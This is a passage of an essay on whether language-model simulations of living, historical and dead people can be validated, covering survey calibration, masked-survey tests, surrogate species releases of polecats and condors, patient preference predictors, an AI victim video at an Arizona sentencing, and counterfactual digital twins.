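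Historians run less risk if they use a simulation to decide which records to check. If a model predicted that Methodists in some county were more likely than Anglicans to sign petitions for women's suffrage, a historian could then look up the petitions. The conclusion would rest on the petitions, so a bad model would waste the historian's time but would not supply false evidence.

### How well do models match living people?

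In the largest test that Hullman and colleagues review, Cui and colleagues simulated 156 randomly selected experiments from psychology and management. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

The second figure greatly weakens the first. If 20 of 100 hypotheses were true, a model that gave significant results for 81% of the true ones and 83% of the false ones would give them for about 16 true hypotheses and 66 false ones. Only 20% of the hypotheses with significant results would be true, no better than choosing at random. This may be too harsh, because the two figures are maximums that may come from different models, and some effects that were not significant in people may be real but small.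 The simulations could also still help show the direction of a real effect. But for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, the share of main effects reproduced fell from 77% to 42%.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, is apparently the study that Varnum cited in support of historical models. Across 70 survey experiments, GPT-4's predictions of 476 effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, compared with about 0.5 in Cui and colleagues' test. Human forecasters did no better than GPT-4. In both studies, the models tended to exaggerate the size of effects.

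Park and colleagues tried to imitate individuals by interviewing about 1,000 people for two hours each and giving a model the interviews. The model reproduced people's answers to a national survey 85% as accurately as they did themselves when they retook it two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the model would get 68% right.

A program that knew nothing about any individual could match that result. Suppose 70% of people, on average, choose the most common answer to a question. A program that always gave that answer would be right 70% of the time, which is 87.5% of the 80% rate at which people repeat their own answers.

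The same arithmetic helps explain a more recent success. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. If 70% of people prefer one life, a model that always picks it will agree with 70% of them, but two people chosen at random will agree only 58% of the time. The model does have to predict which life most people prefer, which is useful, but it doesn't have to predict how individuals differ.

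### Right totals, wrong people

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured how well models predict individuals' differences from the average answer. For each question, they subtracted the average human answer from both the person's answer and the model's prediction, then compared the remainders. In four datasets, the predictions accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in how people differed from the average. Predicting the average answer for everyone scored higher than the model in all four, although this baseline had the advantage of using other people's real answers.

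One possible explanation is that people answer inconsistently, leaving little for a model to predict. To check this, Ahn and colleagues used a survey in which the same people answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation was stable, and the model captured roughly a tenth of what it could have predicted. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1 on a related dataset. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers made its predictions vary almost as much as real answers, but made it worse at predicting which person would give which answer.

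These errors matter less if we only want to know what share of a population held an opinion, because mistakes about individuals can cancel out. But the average answer is the easiest thing to learn from modern text, which often reports poll results. Nobody polled the public in 1875, so a model that estimates averages well for living Americans may not do so for Americans of that time.

Totals for separate questions can also hide how opinions fit together. If half a town supports votes for women and half supports banning alcohol, these could be the same people or two opposing camps. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) tested for this by treating each respondent as a list of 100 answers. It measured the distance from real respondents to the most similar simulated one and divided this by the distance to the most similar other real respondent,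 using the respondents who were hardest to match. A score of 1 means the simulated people resemble the real ones about as closely as another human sample would.

On a survey of Americans' values, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28, where lower is better. A simple program that drew each answer separately from the human totals scored 1.16, although it ignored every connection between opinions and could easily create a devout believer who never prayed. A statistical method that also matched how pairs of answers went together scored 1.04. The comparison favours these two methods because they had access to the human answers. Some stronger models and more elaborate settings came close to the simple program or beat it, but none beat the method that matched pairs.

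Models also have trouble reproducing differences between social groups. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, compared models with surveys of hundreds of narrow groups, defined by characteristics such as country, age, sex and education. The models' median accuracy for a group's answers was about 0.83 out of 1, but their median score for matching which groups were similar and which were different was only about 0.06. Some of these groups probably had few respondents, so chance differences in the survey may have lowered this second score, though they are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

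Fine-tuning on Mexican survey answers moved models' average answers closer to Mexico's, but did not improve how the models represented differences within the country. This is a problem for the proposal to reweight a historical model's answers by social class, because weighting gentry and labourers correctly helps only if the model represents the difference between them roughly correctly.

### Correcting a model with 200 people

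Statistical calibration accepts that the model is wrong and measures by how much. Suppose a model predicts that 62% of a country's adults support some policy. Researchers choose 200 adults at random and ask them. The model predicts that 60% of these 200 will support the policy, but only 51% do. The model is therefore 9 points too high for people it can be checked against, and the researchers subtract this from its figure for the whole country:

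$$62 - (60 - 51) = 53$$

The corrected estimate is 53%. It differs from the 51% in the sample because the model gives the whole country a slightly higher figure than it gives these 200 people, which suggests that the sample happens to contain slightly too few supporters. In general, with *f* for the model's prediction and *Y* for a person's real answer, Hullman and colleagues give the estimate as:

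$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i\right)$$

*N* is the number of people the model simulates, *n* is the number the researchers question, and *X* is the information the model receives about each person. The people questioned must be a random sample of the population, or a sample that researchers can weight correctly, and their answers must not have been used to train the model. The method does not require the model to be accurate.

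A poor model makes the correction less precise. With the 200 people alone, the margin of error would be about 6.9 points either way. Suppose the model simulates so many people that chance hardly affects its 62%. The margin then falls only to about 6.8 points if the model predicts 75% of the individual answers correctly, and to about 4.2 if it predicts 90% correctly. Gains in practice have been modest. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, and the result was about as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have been.

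For a population with no respondents, *n* is zero and the term in brackets cannot be calculated. A researcher could borrow the 9-point correction from a living population and report 53% for the people of 1875 as well. But if the model's estimate was 9 points too low for 1875, the true figure would be 71%, and the borrowed correction would have doubled the error from 9 points to 18.

Surviving letters cannot replace the 200 people either, unless the letter-writers were effectively a random sample. Hullman and colleagues describe an extension for samples that are not random, but it needs a correct model of either how people entered the sample or how they answer. Nobody can check either model for people who left no records.

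### Hiding part of a survey

In a masked test, researchers withhold a known population's answers from a method, use the method to reconstruct them, and compare the reconstruction with the real answers. This can show how large the error was in a case similar to the lost population, but it can't measure the error for the lost population itself.

Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, tested a model on the General Social Survey, which has recorded Americans' opinions and behaviour since 1972. Many of its questions have appeared only once or twice, so most trends have gaps. The model combined the wording of a question, each respondent's pattern of answers and the year. Kim and Lee hid about a tenth of the combinations of question and year, such as everyone's answers to one question in 1990, then trained the model on the rest and used it to predict the hidden answers. They repeated this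 until they had hidden every combination once.

| Position of the hidden year | Cases | Average error in the share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Between years with known answers | 6,051 | 3.4 points |
| Before the first known year | 1,401 | 4.6 points |
| After the last known year | 1,406 | 4.9 points |

Overall, about 74% of the predictions were within 5 points of the real figure. Reconstructing answers from the years before a question was first asked is the most relevant case for history, and an average error of 4.6 points would be good enough for many purposes.

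Kim and Lee report that accuracy declined only slightly with distance in time. Predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the real figures when the hidden year was one year before the first known answers, and 0.96 when it was eight or more years before. But, as with the weather ratings, correlation does not measure the size of the errors. The average error rose more noticeably, from 3.5 points when the nearest known year was less than three years away to 4.7 points when it was further away.

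A simple trend line for each question had a slightly lower average error overall than the model, 3.0 points against 3.8. But the trend line needs data from at least two years, whereas the model had an average error of about 5 points with only one. For questions with no responses in its training data, the model came within 5 points only 17.5% of the time.

Kim and Lee also compared their predictions with independent traces, namely polls by other organisations. In 624 cases where the General Social Survey had not asked the question that year, the predictions differed from the polls by 12.0 points on average. This is a large difference, but the survey's own results differed from such polls by almost as much, 11.2 points, in years when both asked the question. The model's reconstruction of support for same-sex marriage closely followed polls going back to 1992, well before the first answers it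 had learned from. It also produced figures for 1972 to 1991, but none of the matched polls covers those years.

Kim and Lee's results are impressive, but the population they hid was not really absent. They hid the 1990 answers to one question but kept the same people's answers to other questions. Scrambling the information about respondents lowered a measure of accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5, from 0.857 to 0.720, while scrambling the year lowered it only to 0.849. The model therefore seems to have learned about a period mostly from the people who answered the survey in it, and no such answers exist for a vanished population.

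Removing whole groups of related questions raised the average error to 5.3 points. A test closer to the 1875 case would hide every answer from everyone surveyed in a given year, leaving only books and newspapers from that time.

### Polecats before ferrets

Conservationists also practise on a population they can observe, by releasing a common species before a rarer relative. By the winter of 1985–86, only ten black-footed ferrets remained in the species' last known population, in Wyoming, and biologists soon brought the survivors into captivity. *Predation on Black-Footed Ferrets (Mustela nigripes) and Siberian Polecats (M. eversmannii)* (Biggins, 2000) describes how a team released 55 Siberian polecats to prepare for returning the ferrets to the wild. The two species are so closely related that they can produce fertile young together.

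The team sterilised the polecats, fitted them with radio transmitters, and released them among prairie dogs in Colorado and Wyoming in 1989 and 1990. Some had grown up in cages, others had spent six to eight weeks in a large indoor enclosure with soil, burrows and live prairie dogs, and five were wild animals from China. In 1991 the team released the first captive-bred ferrets, all cage-reared, and tracked 37 of them.

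Predators turned out to be the main danger, and it was much better to learn this from polecats than from some of the last ferrets. *Mortality of Siberian polecats and black-footed ferrets released onto prairie dog colonies* (Biggins, Miller and colleagues, 2011) reports that 55 of the 92 tracked animals died, 46 of them killed by predators, mostly coyotes. At the Colorado site, no captive-reared polecat survived more than three days.

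The trial also gave weak evidence about how to rear ferrets. Wild-born polecats survived best. Those with experience of the enclosure came next, measured by deaths per distance travelled, but did not do significantly better than cage-reared ones. Among ferrets released later, from 1992 to 1995, those reared in pens survived ten times as well as those reared in cages. The polecat trial had favoured the better rearing method but gave little idea of how large the benefit would be, and a team that insisted on a significant result might have abandoned the pens.

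The two species are hard to compare because the team released them in different places. About 88% of the wild-born polecats survived for ten days, compared with 51% of the captive-bred ferrets. The ferrets' site had the fewest predators, partly because people had removed 66 coyotes and 63 badgers beforehand, so survival should have been easier there. This strengthens the case that captivity harmed the ferrets, although five wild polecats is a very small sample. Wild ferrets are a better comparison. In the population the captive ferrets came from, 93% survived for a month, compared with 49% of the released ferrets.

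Polecats were less informative about feeding and activity times. Captive-bred polecats lost about 1.7% of their body weight per day after release, while female ferrets lost 0.6% and males roughly kept theirs. Judging from polecats alone, the team would have worried too much about whether ferrets could feed themselves. Biggins, Hanebury and colleagues (2011), in *Black-footed ferrets and Siberian polecats as ecological surrogates and ecological equivalents*, also found that ferrets were most active after midnight, whereas polecats had no strong preference for any part of the day or night. They concluded that polecats are "not perfect surrogates" but still provided critical insight into predation.

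Biologists held a similar rehearsal for releasing California condors. In 1988, when only 28 of the birds remained, all in zoos, they began preparing to release Andean condors in California. They used only females so that the species could not establish itself there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1 of 4 Andean Condor Chicks Dies on Trip*. Keepers had raised these birds in the same way as California condors, according to San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance's *Colombia’s Natural Heritage Returns*. The trial helped biologists improve their release methods and identify threats, and one bird died after hitting a power line, according to Science Notes' *The Incas' Sacred Bird*. Biologists began releasing California condors in 1992.

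The rehearsal did not show which danger would matter most elsewhere. Cade, Osborn and colleagues (2004) report in *Commentary on Released California Condors Gymnogyps californianus in Arizona* that 20 of the 54 condors released in Arizona between 1996 and 2002 died, mainly of lead poisoning. A short trial with a few birds in another state could easily have missed this danger, even if the two species are equally vulnerable to lead.

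In both programmes, biologists could eventually release the rare species and find out where the rehearsal had misled them. A historian who rehearses a method on the Americans of 1990 can't make the same check for those of 1875, because they can no longer be surveyed.

### Does the error stay the same?

Masked surveys and surrogate species both rely on the assumption that a method's error in the known population is close to its error in the lost one. This assumption can hold even when the two populations differ. If a model's errors for 1875 were exactly the same as its errors for 1990, a correction based on 1990 would remove them completely.

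Errors are probably not usually this stable, because they vary even among living people. Models reproduced far fewer effects in experiments on race and gender than in other experiments. Kim and Lee's predictions were less accurate for people with little education or low incomes, although the differences were small. Such people also left the fewest records in the past, so testing a method mainly on well-documented groups will probably overstate its accuracy.

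Over longer periods, correcting for an error measured in one period can make ratings for another worse, as the weather ratings that Creanga and Dinu collected show. Gemini's ratings were 1.01 points too warm for 1900 to 1949 but 0.33 points too cold for the 1500s. Subtracting the 1900 to 1949 error from the ratings for the 1500s would have made them 1.34 points too cold, four times the original error. The same correction would have made the ratings for the 1500s worse for all six models in the study.

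Researchers can probe the assumption by widening the gap in steps. With survey data, they could train a method only on people questioned since 2010, then test it on those questioned in 2005, 1995, 1985 and 1975. If the error stays at about 4 points, applying the method to a somewhat earlier period becomes more credible. If the error grows steadily, they can allow for further growth. If it changes direction without a clear pattern, they have no basis for correcting estimates for earlier periods.

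Researchers could also test a method across differences other than time. Before imitating labourers who could not write, they could withhold data on everyone who left school early and see whether a method trained on graduates can reconstruct the early leavers' opinions. They could do the same with a whole country. For animals, they could test a rearing method on several related species, starting with the closest. If pens helped both polecats and more distant relatives, it would be more reasonable to expect them to help ferrets.

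The results can then give a range instead of a single correction. Suppose that, across these tests, the method's estimates were anywhere from 6 points too low to 9 points too high. If it gives 62% for the lost population, the true figure would lie between 53% and 68%, provided the error there falls within the same range. Historians would still have to defend that assumption with other evidence, because the century between the Americans of 1875 and those of 1975 is twice as long as any gap the General Social Survey can cover.

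## What can be checked about a simulation of one dead person?

Mistakes about individuals can cancel out in an estimate for a whole population, but not in a simulation of one dead person. A 70% success rate among other people does not show whether the simulation's answer to a particular question matches what that person would have said.

One person also leaves much less evidence of each behaviour than a population does. In a population, thousands of people may face the same situation, so researchers can count how many respond in each way. But a single person meets most situations once or never. Suppose a philosopher discussed free will in only one interview, and defended it. That answer is only 1.5 times as likely from someone who would defend free will nine times in ten as from someone who would defend it six times in ten, and nobody can ask the philosopher again. Researchers could study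 similar people instead, but a simulation of an individual is supposed to capture how that person differed from them.

### The Dennett experiment

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who wrote about consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett, who was still alive, ten philosophical questions. They then asked the model the same questions and collected four answers to each, without selecting the best ones.

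For each question, 25 experts on Dennett's work tried to pick out his answer from the five. They were right 51% of the time, whereas guessing would give 20% and the researchers had predicted 80%. If the experts guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the real answer, they recognised it about 39% of the time. On two of the ten questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. A group of 302 philosophy blog readers did about as well as the experts, though some of them may also have known Dennett's work well. Another 98 ordinary participants were close to chance at telling the model's answers from a human philosopher's.

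This was impressive for a model that is now very old, but the test measured whether the answers sounded like Dennett's. An answer could fool an expert and still defend a view Dennett rejected. A stricter test could use his ten real answers to check whether the model took the same position on each question.

Dennett died in 2024, so nobody can ask him new questions or find out which of the model's answers he would have endorsed. Researchers could still give the study's ten questions to a newer model and recruit new judges, but the model's training data may include the published study, and the judges may have read it. They could also use questions that interviewers asked him late in life.

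### Predicting what a patient would choose

When a patient is too ill to make decisions, a relative usually has to choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this rule into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. Better predictions help only with the factual question.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that researchers cannot find out what patients want while they are incapacitated, so most studies use imagined cases. Patients say what treatment they would want if, for example, a stroke left them in a coma, and their relatives or other representatives independently predict their answers. A 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 pairs of answers. The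 predictions matched the patients' answers about 68% of the time.

As in the tests on living people, a high success rate may show little knowledge of the individual. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered imagined strokes, and the relatives' predictions were right 76.5% of the time overall. One question was whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment:

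| | Patient wanted the drug | Patient did not |
|---|---|---|
| Relative predicted yes | 191 | 4 |
| Relative predicted no | 4 | 1 |

The relatives were right about 192 of the 200 patients, or 96%. But a program that always predicted yes would have been right about 195. Only five patients did not want the drug, and relatives identified just one of them. A statistic called kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement, *pₒ*, with the agreement expected by chance, *pₑ*:

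$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.960 - 0.951}{1 - 0.951} \approx 0.18$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On a question about joining one kind of clinical trial, kappa was −0.02, so the relatives did no better than chance.

### A model trained on the patient

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model on a patient's own data, such as emails, health records and questionnaires. An earlier proposal would have used only surveys of people with similar characteristics, and critics thought this failed to respect the patient as an individual.

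*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) replies to the many objections to the personal version. The most relevant one here is that the model could default to the most common view in its original training text, so a patient with unusual views would get an ordinary person's answer. Earp and colleagues call this a technical problem, because developers can adjust how strongly fine-tuning changes a model. That is reasonable, and researchers could check it by testing the model on living people who disagree with the majority.

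Other critics point out that people polish their social media posts for an audience. Earp and colleagues answer that people may also polish what they tell a doctor when planning future care. Some critics want certainty about the patient's wishes, and Earp and colleagues reply that relatives can't provide it either. They concede that the case for a predictor would be strongest if it clearly outperformed relatives, but even one that only equalled them could help patients who have no relatives.

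Starke and colleagues, two of whom had been among the critics, built a first prototype using survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants (*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, 2025). The prototype's average accuracy was 70.6%, about the same as relatives usually achieve. As with the stroke study, one has to compare this with the score for always choosing the most common answer. The test also used people who could state their preferences, so it is weaker evidence about patients who can't.

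Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can fully validate a prediction for an incapacitated patient, because the patient may die or may have changed by the time of recovery. They suggest studying people who were close to losing capacity and comparing predictions from earlier data with what these people said shortly before losing it and, if possible, after recovery.

This would be a more realistic test, but including only patients who recover introduces selection bias. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* reports that Ahmad, who is developing models with patient data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. Suppose 60 of 100 patients would want life support and 40 would not. Doctors give it to all of the first group and half of the second. Half of the treated patients in each group recover, and the untreated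 patients die. Then 30 of the 40 survivors would have wanted treatment. A program that always predicted "treat" would be right for 75% of the survivors but only 60% of all the patients.

It can also be unclear what a predictor should predict. A post on a BMJ blog describes how a group planning a resuscitation predictor had to ask whether it should predict the instruction a patient had on file or the one the patient would have wanted. A model trained on the instructions on file could repeat any mistakes in them.

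### The victim who spoke in court

In November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, in a road-rage incident in Arizona. At the sentencing hearing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video of an AI-generated likeness of him addressing the court. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) reports that Wales had struggled to write her own statement but could hear in her head what her brother would say. The likeness told Horcasitas that in another life they "probably could have been friends", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

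Wales wrote the script and the AI supplied the face and voice, so Wales was the one simulating Pelkey's opinions. The judge said he loved the video, and ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reports that he felt its forgiveness was "genuine". He sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter, a year more than prosecutors had requested.

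On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals threw out the sentence but upheld the conviction. Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* that the court allowed the genuine recordings of Pelkey in the video but found the synthetic part unreliable, because it presented the sister's imagined statements as coming from him. Telling the judge that the video was artificial did not solve this. The court could not determine exactly how the video had affected the sentence. Although the video's message was forgiveness, Horcasitas's trial lawyer, who did not object at the time, now believes it made the sentence longer (Law360, *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*).

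CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* (2026) reports that prosecutors and the family's lawyer had defended the video as an accurate representation of Pelkey's character. Evidence could support that claim. If Pelkey had repeatedly forgiven people who hurt him, for instance, that would be a reason to think he was forgiving. But it would not show that he would have forgiven the man who shot him, since even a forgiving person may have limits. He could not have answered that question in an earlier letter or conversation, because it arose only when he was fatally shot.

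In *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), Wales says she is prepared to read the same script herself at the resentencing. The judge would then hear it as a sister's belief about her brother, which is much easier to defend because Wales can testify to what she believes.

### Holding back the last writings

For someone who wrote a lot, the most obvious test is to train a model on everything they wrote up to a certain date and see whether it predicts what they wrote afterwards. Dennett's last books and interviews would suit this well. The test compares the model's answers with the person's real ones, and it checks whether the model can predict what they said about new subjects instead of repeating what they said about old ones.

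Testing whether a model can predict a philosopher's late opinions takes more material than most people leave. If the model correctly predicts 14 of 20 opinions, its success rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. The right baseline is a model of a typical philosopher of the same school. If that baseline were right 60% of the time, researchers would need about 180 separate questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that a 70% accurate model of the individual is better. Even a prolific author may not have expressed 180 clear and unrelated opinions in a few years.

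Researchers should also separately score the questions on which the person changed their mind. Late essays often reuse early arguments, so a model that only repeats the person's early views could do well overall.

A general-purpose model has probably been trained on a famous person's last works before anyone starts fine-tuning it. Researchers would need a base model whose training data predates those works, or unpublished writings to test it on. Even then, a good score for predicting an author's late essays is only weak evidence about what the author would have told a doctor.

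### Private letters and people who knew the writer

Private letters can provide independent evidence for testing a model trained only on public writing. They are especially useful for finding views that the person hid from the public. If a model of a cheerful columnist predicts cheerfulness in every setting, but the columnist's letters are full of despair, the model has captured only a public persona.

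Letters are also written for an audience, and the views in them can become outdated. Earp and colleagues imagine a predictor that cites a 1990 email in which a man, upset about a friend's father, said he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. They rightly call this relevant but not decisive, since he might feel differently decades later. The letters that would best test a model of someone's private views are often also the best for training it, so builders face a trade-off.

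People who knew the dead person can judge things that no document covers, but medical studies suggest treating their judgments with caution. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists studies involving dementia in which the median agreement between patients and the people predicting their wishes was 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. One study it covers linked earlier discussions to better predictions, but *I Wish I Knew* reports that such conversations may not significantly improve accuracy. Relatives may also be partly describing themselves. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people could not entirely set aside their own wishes when deciding for a partner.

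A fairer test would hide the source of each answer. Relatives could try to pick out an unpublished passage by the dead person from several simulated ones, as Dennett's experts did. Before seeing the simulation, they could also write down what they expect the person to say. Several relatives who independently made the same prediction would be more convincing than several who approved of a video after watching it together, though a family can share a mistaken memory. In Pelkey's case, the person who knew him also wrote the script, so her approval was not an independent check.

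### How often people contradict themselves

No simulation can predict a person's answers perfectly if that person sometimes answers the same question differently. Suppose someone answers yes-or-no questions twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their first answers, and gives the same answer 80% of the time. If they are equally inconsistent on every question, and give their usual answer with probability *q*, the rate at which they repeat themselves is *c* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)². The best possible predictor always chooses the usual answer, so its accuracy is:

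$$q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2c-1}}{2}$$

With *c* = 0.8, the ceiling is about 89%. It is lower if the inconsistency is concentrated in some of the questions. For example, a person who is completely consistent on 60% of questions and answers the rest at random has a ceiling of 80%. A model that scored 95% on either person would probably have seen some of the answers.

A mediocre score should be judged against the best possible score. Predicting 70% of someone's answers is quite good if that ceiling is 75%, but much less so if it is 95%. The 85% that Park and colleagues reported for their interview-based simulations already accounts for people's inconsistency.

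To estimate how consistently a dead person answered questions, researchers have to find repeated questions in the record. A philosopher may have answered the same interview question a dozen times, but probably with a rehearsed reply, which would make the ceiling on a simulation's accuracy look too high. Most people leave no such repetitions, so researchers would have to use a figure from living people. If someone gave different answers at 40 and at 70, they may have changed their mind rather than answered at random, so researchers have to specify the age at which the simulation is meant to represent them.

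People who want others to consult a simulation of them after they die could answer the same questions on two occasions while alive and mark the model's predictions. Earp and colleagues report a similar suggestion for medicine, in which a model drafts a patient's instructions for future care and the patient corrects them. This is probably the best check available, though people may accept a plausible draft too readily. The check also covers only the questions someone thought to ask. For example, if Pelkey had approved a simulation of himself in October 2021, it would have contained no answer from him about the man who shot him a month later.

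## What would accuracy mean for people who never existed?

Pelkey never had the chance to decide whether to forgive the man who shot him. Guessing what he would have decided therefore differs from guessing what a lost letter said, because the letter contained actual words. Asking what a perfectly informed and impartial Pelkey would have decided is a third kind of question, because no such person ever lived. A simulation can produce equally fluent answers to all three questions, but each has a different standard of accuracy.

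| Case | Example | What an answer could be right about | Evidence that could bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact nobody recorded | How an American farm labourer voted in 1875 | What he did | A newly found document or other independent trace |
| Real people in conditions that never occurred | How he would have voted by secret ballot | What he would have done, if that was settled | Similar people who did vote in secret |
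| An idealised or invented person | How he would have voted if he had known every relevant fact and had no biases | Only what follows from the description | The description, and tests of consistency |

An unrecorded fact is the simplest case, because there is a truth even if nobody ever finds it. For example, someone who skipped a survey question may have had a firm opinion. Kim and Lee tested their model on answers they had hidden themselves, and it did worst when the chance of hiding an answer depended on the answer itself. Answers missing from real surveys may often follow this pattern, since people with unpopular views have a reason to keep quiet.

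### Same-sex marriage before surveys asked about it

The General Social Survey first asked in 1988 whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry, and did not ask again until 2004. Kim and Lee wanted to know how Americans of the 1970s would have answered. Surveys tend to add a question only after an issue becomes prominent, so they often miss the start of a change in opinion.

The question about the 1970s covers two cases. Some people in 1975 had a definite view, though nobody recorded it. Many others had probably never thought about the matter and would have made up an answer if an interviewer had asked. Kim and Lee mention a theory that people often answer surveys this way, drawing on partly inconsistent ideas that the question brings to mind. The second group had no opinion to recover, so we can only ask what they would have said if interviewed.

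Accuracy would depend on the interview we imagine, including how the question is worded. When Kim and Lee put two versions of the question to their model, agreement was slightly lower for the version with the word "should". Accuracy would also depend on what else we imagine changing. Adding one question to the 1975 survey would have left the country much as it was. But if we ask what Americans would have said after ten years of public debate, the answer could depend on how that debate went. A claim about what they "would have said" is too vague to be right or wrong until someone specifies the conditions.

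The survey asked nearly every year whether sexual relations between adults of the same sex were wrong, which gives some evidence about the version with one added question but no direct check. Kim and Lee write that a rival statistical method underestimates support for same-sex marriage in the 1970s and 1980s. The 1988 answers allow a comparison for the end of that period, but there is no measured figure for the 1970s, so all one can say about that decade is that the two methods disagree.

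### Two possible answers, only one observed

Statisticians describe conditions that did not occur using potential outcomes, the results a person would have under each of two conditions. Suppose the imaginary town of 1875 votes on women's suffrage. For voter *i*, let *Yᵢ(0)* be the vote by show of hands and *Yᵢ(1)* the vote by secret ballot, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The effect of secrecy on that voter is *Yᵢ(1)* − *Yᵢ(0)*. A voter takes part in only one of the two votes, so nobody can observe the other outcome.

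An experiment can still measure the average effect. If the town randomly assigned half its voters to vote by show of hands and the other half to vote in secret, the two groups would be similar apart from chance, so any large difference between their results would be due to secrecy.

Suppose half of the voters say yes in each group. The average effect is zero, but this could mean that secrecy changes nobody's vote or that it reverses everyone's:

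| Possible town | Yes both ways | No in public, yes in secret | Yes in public, no in secret | No both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Half switch | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Everybody switches | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

All three towns would produce the same results in the experiment. In general, if a share *p₀* say yes in public and *p₁* say yes in secret, the share who would switch from no to yes lies in this range:

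$$\max(0,\;p_1-p_0)\;\le\;\text{share switching from no to yes}\;\le\;\min(p_1,\;1-p_0)$$

Here the range is 0% to 50%. As with the town's letters, a larger sample would not narrow it. The range is narrower when the totals are closer to 0% or 100%. If 10% said yes in public and 20% in secret, between 10% and 20% would switch from no to yes.

Assumptions can narrow the range too. If people who say yes in public are at least as likely as others to say yes in secret, no more than 25% switch from no to yes. If secrecy never turns a yes into a no, nobody switches in either direction, because the totals are equal. We can't tell from the totals whether either assumption is true.

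Observing the same people under both conditions would help, although they might remember their first vote or change their minds before the second. It is too late to arrange this for the town of 1875. Old records rarely show how the same person voted under both conditions, and a properly secret ballot leaves no record of how each person voted.

### The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a particular person or thing. Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, proposes using twins to generate both potential outcomes for each person, then testing them at five levels:

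| Level | What researchers compare | In the voting example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Overall results in each condition | Simulated and real totals for each way of voting |
| 1 | Results within subgroups | The same totals for labourers, shopkeepers and so on |
| 2 | Each person's observed result | Simulated and real votes of each person who raised a hand |
| 3 | The average effect | The simulated effect of secrecy and its effect in a randomised experiment |
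| 4 | Results under different assumptions | Whether conclusions change if the link between a person's two votes changes |

A simulator can pass Level 0 with errors that cancel out between subgroups, and pass Level 1 while assigning individuals the wrong votes. Level 2 would catch those mistakes, but only for the vote each person actually cast. Level 4 also includes placebo tests, in which a change that should have no effect must have none in the simulation.

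Laudy argues that Levels 0 to 3 can test claims about averages, but no level can test the link between one person's two outcomes. Simulators that differ only in this link match the observable data equally well. In one of Laudy's examples, a treatment raises an average score from 5 to 6. One simulator implies that 87% of people benefit and another that only 61% do, and no data on the two sets of scores can show which is right.

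Laudy gives the possible share of people who benefit as 60% to 100%, but the lower limit should be about 20%, because the two distributions of scores overlap by about 80%. Four in five people could have the same score either way while the rest gained a lot.

### Testing one condition and trusting another

Before using a twin's answer for a condition that a person did not face, researchers have to assume that the simulator's accuracy carries over to it. Laudy calls this transportability and adds an allowance, *δ*, for accuracy lost along the way. For yes-or-no answers, if *ε* is the largest error in the tested condition, the error in the average effect is at most:

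$$\varepsilon + (\varepsilon + \delta)$$

Suppose nobody in a town has ever voted in secret, and a simulator's totals for votes by show of hands are within 3 points of the real ones. If *δ* is 2 points, the estimated effect of secrecy is off by at most 8 points. If *δ* is 20, it could be off by 26. We can't tell from shows of hands which value of *δ* is closer to the truth.

Laudy expects *δ* to be small when the two conditions are similar, the simulator handles both the same way, and the test data include some of each. It may be large when a condition is new to the simulator or affects people through a different mechanism. For example, a model trained on old newspapers might have learned how people argued in public but little about what they did when nobody was watching.

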